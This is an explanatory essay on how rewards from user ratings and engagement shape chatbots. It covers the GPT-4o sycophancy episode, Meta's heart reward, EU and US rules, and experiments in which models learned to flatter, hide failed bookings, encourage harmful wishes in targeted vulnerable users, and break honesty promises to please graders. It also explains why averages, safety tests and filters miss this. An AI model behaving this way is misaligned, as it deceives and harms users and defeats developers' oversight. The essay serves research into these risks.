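People may return to a chatbot because it is good, as they do to good doctors, books and friends. Chai Research's *Applied Research* says that engagement and revenue rise only when the AI gets better. Some evidence supports this. At Chai, rewarding a model for avoiding replies that users rejected improved retention more than rewarding it for keeping users talking. At Meta, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, while engagement rose. People have a reason to leave a chatbot that slips out of character or refuses harmless requests, and an engagement reward can help fix those faults. Outsiders also should not assume they know better than an adult who enjoys a nightly chat.

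The trouble is that return visits combine this kind of value with its opposite. Kirk and colleagues sorted the people in their four-week trial by whether liking and wanting went up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

If return visits follow wanting, a reward based on them would count everyone in the left-hand column as a success, although a third of those people liked the chatbot less than before. It would count as failures the 13.8% who enjoyed the chatbot more without getting attached to it. Warmth made the worrying combination, wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, more common. It affected about one more person for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

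Waiting longer before computing the reward helps with some of this, as it did for the step-counting apps, because people eventually tire of tricks. It doesn't help with dependence, which keeps people coming back. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users every few weeks how they are doing and whether they are glad they spent time with the companion, and hold back any version that raises usage but makes the answers worse. Such surveys are slow and noisy, and a well-liked companion could influence the answers, but they would measure something that usage logs leave out.

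### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Another clause bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

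Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers manipulative techniques that have the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, as well as those with that objective. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans also say that a system can learn manipulative techniques by itself, for instance by gaming human feedback during reinforcement learning. A company may therefore not be able to excuse a chatbot's guilt-inducing farewell by saying that nobody programmed it. It would be harder to prove that a message causes significant harm by keeping someone online for another five minutes, even if the app sends it every night.

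California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill also required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. The law does not stop a company from training a companion on conversation length or retention.

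Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, forbids chatbot operators from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, but not on adults, from 1 January 2027. The banned techniques include having the chatbot urge minors to come back for companionship or act hurt when they try to leave.

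## ChatGPT in April 2025: rewarding the thumbs-up

In April 2025 ChatGPT, a general assistant with about 500 million weekly users, began to flatter them as though it were a companion app. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the default model, using a reward based partly on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), and a longer one dated 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

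### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning, using a weighted mix of rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had already been using such ratings in some form. Neither account gives the new reward's weight or explains how clicks were converted into a score.

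OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its engineers test many small adjustments separately before they combine them, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a frank reply or a flattering one, and the frank reply earns 0.20 more reward. Each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the formula for the best policy gives these results:

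| Changes made | Lead of the frank reply | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2% |
| One | 0.12 | 8% |
| Two | 0.04 | 31% |
| All three | −0.04 | 69% |

A test of any single change would find flattery in 8% of replies, which testers might not notice.

OpenAI is certain that it added the rating reward and that the new model was more sycophantic, but it is less certain that the reward caused the increase. It calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens broadly. Training the same model again without the rating reward would test the reward's effect directly, but OpenAI does not report doing so in either account.

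Later reporting is more definite about the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*. They report that teams at OpenAI examined the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Researchers had used a simulation to warn of this kind of failure in 2024.

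### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI's offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

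The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same measure as the training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably earn more of them in a test, whether it has become more useful or more flattering.

OpenAI also considered usage when deciding which version to release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return daily. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe return visits as a training reward, but choosing a version partly because users return more often has a similar effect.

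OpenAI and three of its employees gave different accounts of how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Gushing praise is partly a matter of tone, so both accounts may describe the same complaint. People who read the replies noticed a problem that had not shown up in the measurements.

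### Withdrawal and later changes

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about unearned praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the flattery quickly, the company changed the system prompt late that night. This prompt contains the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, and it finished about 24 hours later.

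The March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to restore an even older version because it would lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had begun to receive puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. So the thumbs-up reward in the April update can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy that spring.

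OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over problems such as deception or flaws in personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and much more weight for long-term satisfaction in using feedback. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared GPT-5 with the earlier model found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

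Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. More use may not mean that users are better off. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because people who are already struggling use ChatGPT more.

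OpenAI's safety tests have since drawn more on real use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for forbidden content with conversations representing difficult cases from production data, chosen because existing models did not yet handle them well. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its answers will be graded or rewarded. Such tests can reveal a failure after training, but developers still have to decide how much users' ratings should count during training.

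### Who rates, and when

Few people rate replies, and those who do may not be typical. In this invented example, 10,000 people receive a flattering reply and another 10,000 receive a frank one:

| Reply | People pleased | Thumbs-up | People displeased | Thumbs-down | Share of ratings that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1,000 | 50 | 9,000 | 9 | 85% |
| Frank | 8,000 | 16 | 2,000 | 10 | 62% |

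Eight times as many people like the frank reply, but the flattering one gets better ratings because the few people who like it are much more likely to give a thumbs-up. Collecting more ratings would not help, since the same kinds of people would give them.

The mix of raters can also change as models improve. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They point out that users may complain less about basic failures as these become rarer, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the ratings. A developer comparing this year's ratings with last year's may therefore be comparing different groups of people.

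Users also rate advice before most of its consequences appear. Someone who asks whether to leave their job can rate the answer within seconds, but may need a year to find out whether it was good. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, gives an extreme example. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the more than a million words of transcripts. Brooks took nearly a month to realise what had happened. When he reported it, one reply from OpenAI's support team advised him to give a thumbs-down to any response that was incorrect or otherwise problematic, but he would have had little reason to do so while he believed ChatGPT.

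### What Meta's model learned from hearts

Meta has described its training on ratings in more detail than OpenAI has. Han and colleagues took a million replies from Meta AI, a tenth of which had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama using rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, the first two learned from annotators' labels. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. They compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts.

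| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first row comes from a live test with at least a million prompts per version. A million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, so the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is wide, from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent although some people sent several.

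The reward model's average predicted rate of hearts rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions, close to the real gains given the uncertainty. Users did give more hearts, but often as a goodbye. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. The model learned to say goodbye, in one case right after the user had said hello. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai's engagement label had the opposite bias, so it would give a low score to a "good night" that Meta's reward model would score highly.

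The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the model for rightly refusing a request. Han and colleagues relied on the other two rewards to correct this. When the rewards are added together, enough hearts can make up for a less helpful reply. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. This would probably prevent misplaced goodbyes, but not flattery that annotators also rate as helpful.

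Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These conversations often have no correct answer for users to check a reply against, so a pleasant tone may count for more.

### Do users reward what harms them?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves in it and read an AI's response. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In each, some people got a sycophantic AI, which affirmed what they had done, and the others got one that did not. The table shows how the answers of people with the sycophantic AI differed from the others'.

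| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again, so rewards based on either ratings or return visits would favour it. People may not have noticed a problem partly because its replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

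The second experiment is closer to real use, but nobody could check who had been in the right. The researchers asked for conflicts similar to ones in which online readers had blamed the person asking, but some participants may still have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did. The main finding has held up in a larger sample. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report, from three experiments with 2,405 people, that a single interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

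Sharma and colleagues examined real conversations with Claude for three kinds of disempowerment, in which the assistant distorts a user's beliefs about reality, replaces their value judgements with its own, or leads them to act against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Typically, Claude confirmed a user's existing belief, such as that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

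The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over about a year. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms than to the average conversation, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings varied with the type of harm. They were still above average when people had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when people had acted against their values or made judgements that did not reflect those values. Part of that contrast comes from the method, because the researchers often identified the second group by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. Still, it suggests that users give harmful conversations low ratings when they notice the harm, and can give them high ratings when they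 don't.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. People who ask for personal advice may also be more generous raters, even among conversations on the same subject. But the results agree with those of Cheng and colleagues, who did vary the replies.

Anthropic's usual training signal was less biased than the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the best answers with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering replies by much, so a reward model of this kind would not have driven Claude towards such replies or removed them. The researchers suggest training reward models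 directly to favour replies that empower users.

### Learning from what users write next

A thumbs-down shows that something went wrong but not what. A follow-up message such as "make them creative" is more useful because it specifies what to change. Jin and colleagues, at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used two methods to train Llama-3.1-8B on such messages from WildChat.

The first method uses messages in which a user retries a request and gives feedback. The model rewrites its previous reply based on this message, and training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The second method also works for requests that the user didn't follow up. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in up to five points, such as a liking for statistics. The model being trained writes 64 replies to a request, a reward model given the summary ranks them, and training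 favours the highest-ranked reply over the lowest-ranked.

In the evaluation, OpenAI's o3 simulated the user and compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original replies. The table includes versions trained without the user's feedback or history.

| Training | Replies preferred to ChatGPT's |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's message | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's message | 52.0% |
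| Reward model without the summary | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the summary | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training that ignored what users had written. Their messages and histories added another three to six points. The messages might have added more in live use. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies in the recorded conversations with new ones from Llama, so users were complaining about answers the model had not given. Ten people who compared replies preferred each new model to the original Llama in more than 70% of cases.

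Users' messages also needed heavy filtering because some contained harmful feedback or contradicted earlier requests. Without a reward model to discard poor examples, the gain from rewrites shrank to 2.5 points, so the method still needs a judge to decide which users the model should learn from. Training on messages from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten.

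This method can also teach sycophancy. Suppose a user describes a risky business plan, the model warns them, and they answer, "Be more supportive." If the model's rewrite leaves out the warning, that rewrite becomes the preferred reply, and the model learns to leave out such warnings. The summary of the user's preferences might then record that they like encouragement, which would affect their other conversations. Jin and colleagues instruct the model to follow safety and ethical guidelines when it rewrites, even if the user suggests otherwise. That should help with dangerous requests, but leaving out a warning about a risky business plan may not break any guideline.

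One advantage of messages over ratings is that people sometimes come back and describe what happened. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and later wrote that they regretted it, with comments like "I should have listened to my own intuition." A model could learn from such reports which advice had failed and why. But these reports would come only from people who had recognised the mistake and returned, and most of the users who had acted on false beliefs still held them.

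## Simulated users: how a model learns to target the few who can be misled

When ChatGPT became more flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it could not be sure that users' ratings were the cause. In a simulation, researchers can train a model on ratings alone and choose how many of the users are easy to mislead. In a 2024 experiment, a model learned to mislead just those users, even when they were only one in fifty. The underlying problem can arise whenever a system can change the person who supplies its reward.

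### Earning reward by changing the person

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the world is in a state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and the system receives a reward R(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a second kind of state, θ. It stands for everything in a person that affects their judgement, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. The reward now depends on θ, and each action can change θ as well as *s*:

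total reward = Σ R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*)

The sum runs over all the steps of an interaction. To use it, a developer must decide whether to evaluate each step by the person's judgement at that moment, at the start of the interaction, or at the end.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one earns +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, showing him conspiracy theories for *T* steps earns

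−100 + 100 × (*T* − 1) = 100 × (*T* − 2)

This is positive whenever there are more than two steps. A system that maximises Bob's reactions at each moment will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have this objective in practice, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

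A system that counts only the next reward would leave Bob alone. If the interaction goes on indefinitely, converting him earns more discounted reward than leaving him alone once the discount factor γ is above 0.5. The smoking coach Sam used 0.85. Looking ahead let Sam rank help with buying running shoes above an immediate walk, but it can also reward changing people in ways they would reject. Shortening the horizon only partly solves this, because it can create other incentives to influence people, as Carroll and colleagues show.

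Judging everything by the person's initial preferences seems safer, since the system gains nothing by changing them. This works if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the best policy by this measure is to show them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's present preferences may likewise encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would later have questioned. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into that life anyway.

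Training an assistant to satisfy the user's final preferences is no better. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep her on the diet. She would then end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

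Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system had to do nothing in many situations. The mathematics can't settle the question, because the same numbers can describe both a harmful change and a welcome one. If the system had persisted with piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob had hated them at first but come to love them, many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

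### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would find such strategies by trial and error. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users and gives each one or two replies.
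2. A language model playing the user judges the replies. Especially good reactions become thumbs-up labels and especially bad ones thumbs-down.
3. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.

The training algorithm, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two replies to the same message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

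| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on how to carry it out |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To hide the failure |
| Advice | A good experience after doing something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
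| Politics | Agreement with their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, the ticketing software returns an error that the user can't see. The model learned three ways to avoid admitting the error. It said the booking had gone through, carried on as if nothing had happened, or raised doubts about the trip, for instance asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

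The advice setting is the least realistic. Its simulated users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who try it like the result and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this is artificial, but a few real users could well enjoy their first cigarette and thank the chatbot for it.

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, although it gave some bad advice and already agreed too readily about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO, the training algorithm, finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and the best-rated behaviour often contradicted the model's safety training. Small changes in wording that pleased users were apparently enough to start the harmful behaviour. Early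 experiments with a different algorithm gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter much.

### One user in fifty

In these runs, all users rewarded harmful replies. That assumption is reasonable for the booking setting, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded replies that encouraged their harmful wishes. The others were independent and rewarded good advice.

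Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the vulnerable group was smaller still.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps to explain this, because it applies to each conversation separately. Suppose a harmful style of reply starts at 1%, earns 0.5 more reward than good advice from a vulnerable user and 0.5 less from anyone else, and β is 0.1. These are the shares of harmful replies after training:

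| | To vulnerable users | To other users |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell the groups apart | 60% | under 0.01% |
| The model can't tell them apart | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In the second row, the model has to treat everyone alike, so the 98% of users who dislike the harmful style outweigh the 2% who like it. In the first row, the reactions of the 98% affect only the replies to people like them, so they don't discourage the model from using the harmful style with the 2%. The 60% figure would be the same whether vulnerable users were 20% of the total or 0.2%. A real training run needs enough examples to learn to tell the two groups apart, so a very small group would be safer than the formula suggests.

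The model still learned to target gullible users when their descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, as long as something else distinguished them from the other group. A product that stores past conversations gives a model many such clues. Paid raters are better protected, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge a reply and can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share.

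Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only in certain circumstances. Attackers normally plant backdoors deliberately, but here ordinary training on feedback created one, with a type of person as the trigger. The resulting behaviour is also a form of personalisation, one of the benefits developers hope to get from user feedback.

The researchers then took a model trained with 10% vulnerable users and let it write private reasoning before each reply. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often proposed deceiving the user for the user's own benefit. Training had never included such reasoning, so the habit must have spread from the replies. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is poor evidence of intent. The result still suggests that a developer who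 searches the reasoning for openly malicious plans will find few.

### Why averages miss it

A developer who watches the average rating would see almost nothing. In this invented example, ratings run from 0 to 1:

| Users | Share of users | Average rating before training | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 2% | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| Others | 98% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| All | 100% | 0.692 | 0.702 |

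When ratings from the 2% of users who are vulnerable rise by 0.5, the overall average rises by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, an A/B test needs about 16 × 0.3²/0.01², or 14,400 people in each group, to detect the change reliably. A test that large would show an improvement. But 2% of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 is 10 million.

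Standard safety tests also failed to detect the behaviour. Williams and colleagues had expected them to work, because harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others. But training often had no effect on scores for sycophancy or toxic language, even when every user was vulnerable. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the scores were no different from those of the original model. A test made of general questions lacks the cues that trigger the behaviour.

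Another language model could recognise the bad replies in therapy and politics if it read conversations like those used in training. Only the developer has those conversations, so outside evaluators can't easily run this check. A developer would also do better to break the results down by type of user and look for groups whose ratings rise much faster than the rest. But the developer needs some idea of which groups to compare, and the model may have learned a distinction that nobody thought of.

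### Safety data and filters

One way the researchers tried to remove the harm while keeping the benefits of user feedback was to mix in examples from two public collections of preference labels about safe and unsafe replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. One likely reason is that general safety examples don't train a model to change how it treats one particular kind of user. Adding the examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

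The other remedy was to filter the training data with GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers gave it a general question about harm, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale with a strict limit. A fourth version turned the harmful conversations into thumbs-down examples, much like the penalties that worked best in the simulated courtroom. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the better ones did not add up when they were combined.

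In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. To use invented numbers, suppose the judge catches 95% of lies but only 10% of attempts to steer the user away. Among conversations that got a thumbs-up, 5% of those with lies would then pass the filter, compared with 90% of those that steered the user away.

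| Type of reply | Before the filter | After the filter | Share of remaining examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the booking | 60 | 3 | 8% |
| Steer the user away | 30 | 27 | 68% |
| Admit the error | 10 | 10 | 25% |

The filter has increased the share of honest replies in the training data, but it has also more than doubled the share of replies that steer the user. A user who has been lied to will eventually arrive at the airport without a ticket and complain, while one who has been steered into staying at home may never suspect anything.

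In therapy and politics, the judge was good at recognising harm, but the filter still did not fully work because the model kept learning harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had let through. If users give a thumbs-up to the most encouraging of the acceptable replies, each round of training can push the model further towards encouragement, even though no single example looks harmful.

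### Asking for ratings after the outcome

Part of the trouble is that users give ratings before they know how things turned out. These ratings depend on what users expect to happen, so the model can raise them by raising users' expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the outcome before they judge the conversation. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes.

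In the main example, a shop customer wants a television with 8K resolution and can learn about the three on sale only from a chatbot. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy. The software then reveals whether the purchase has 8K resolution, and the simulated customer compares the service with that from another conversation. These comparisons provide the preference labels for training.

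The predicted outcome must not depend on what the chatbot said. Otherwise a chatbot could exaggerate a product's quality and be rewarded for quality the product doesn't have. As long as the prediction is independent, its errors make the reward less accurate but don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead anyone.

With ordinary ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B:

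| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $400 scores 0.8.

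Initial satisfaction did not distinguish the two chatbots, so immediate ratings, however many, would not have shown which one to prefer. The differences after the outcome were large and highly significant. However, the participants were shopping for an assigned requirement at an imaginary shop and read replies written in advance. People spending their own money might check a claim elsewhere.

Hindsight helps most when the outcome is easy to check, and less when the model talks someone out of a decision. People who didn't buy anything had no new information when they gave their second rating, and a traveller steered away from a booking never finds out how the trip would have gone. Hindsight also can't correct a rating if the conversation has changed the person's values. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will look back and approve. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation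 may not capture outcomes that depend on many stages, and most of the problems people take to a therapist probably have outcomes of this kind.

### How far to trust simulated users

The experiment with vulnerable users cannot show how many real people would reward harmful replies, because the researchers' instructions determined which simulated users would do so. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a few such people. They did not train on real users because it would have been expensive and, with subjects such as drug use, hard to justify.

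Evidence from real people supports parts of the argument. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant or to one of two instructed to manipulate them towards a hidden aim. In financial decisions, about 60% of those with a manipulative assistant shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. In emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Because the assistants were instructed to manipulate, the trial shows that people are susceptible, but not that training on their ratings would produce manipulation.

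Real ratings are also much scarcer than simulated ones. At Meta, about one reply in a thousand received a heart. If vulnerable users are 2% of the total and give hearts as often as everyone else, a million replies would bring only 20 hearts from them, which is very little data for learning what sets them apart. A billion replies would bring 20,000. This kind of targeting is therefore a greater risk for products that have very many users or a reward model that can generalise from a few ratings to many similar people.

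The models were small and are now old. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest of these, with 27 billion parameters, is far from the current frontier. A more capable model might recognise the harm and refuse to cause it, but it might also be better at working out what each user will reward. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two. Better algorithms could remove that instability and so allow more harm.

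### Models that side with their grader

The models in the therapy experiment needed only to repeat whatever had earned a thumbs-up. Later research on larger models found that a more capable model can form a belief about how its replies will be judged and act on it, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The "grader" in their study is the automated process that scores a model's answers.

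A model that optimizes for its grader's approval usually behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions, because graders mostly reward what developers intend. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Putting the claims in a prompt would have worked less well, since a model might treat them as false or as part of a test.

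Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise nearly ten times as often when it believed that the grader would reward this, even though it was stated in the same documents that its developers wanted honesty. The difference in how often it broke its promise under the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed what they believed the grader preferred in harmless matters, such as the type of quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the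 grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and none of these versions was the finished product.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while versions that other developers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

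These graders were programs, and no experiment has yet shown the same growth in a model trained on users' ratings. If it did occur there, a model could infer from what users write which of them reward flattery, without needing thousands of ratings to find out. Filters would also become less reliable, because a judge that removes bad conversations is another grader whose preferences a model can learn. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which predicts its graders correctly will earn full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. Safety training might then teach the model what graders reward in particular situations without changing its goal of pleasing them.

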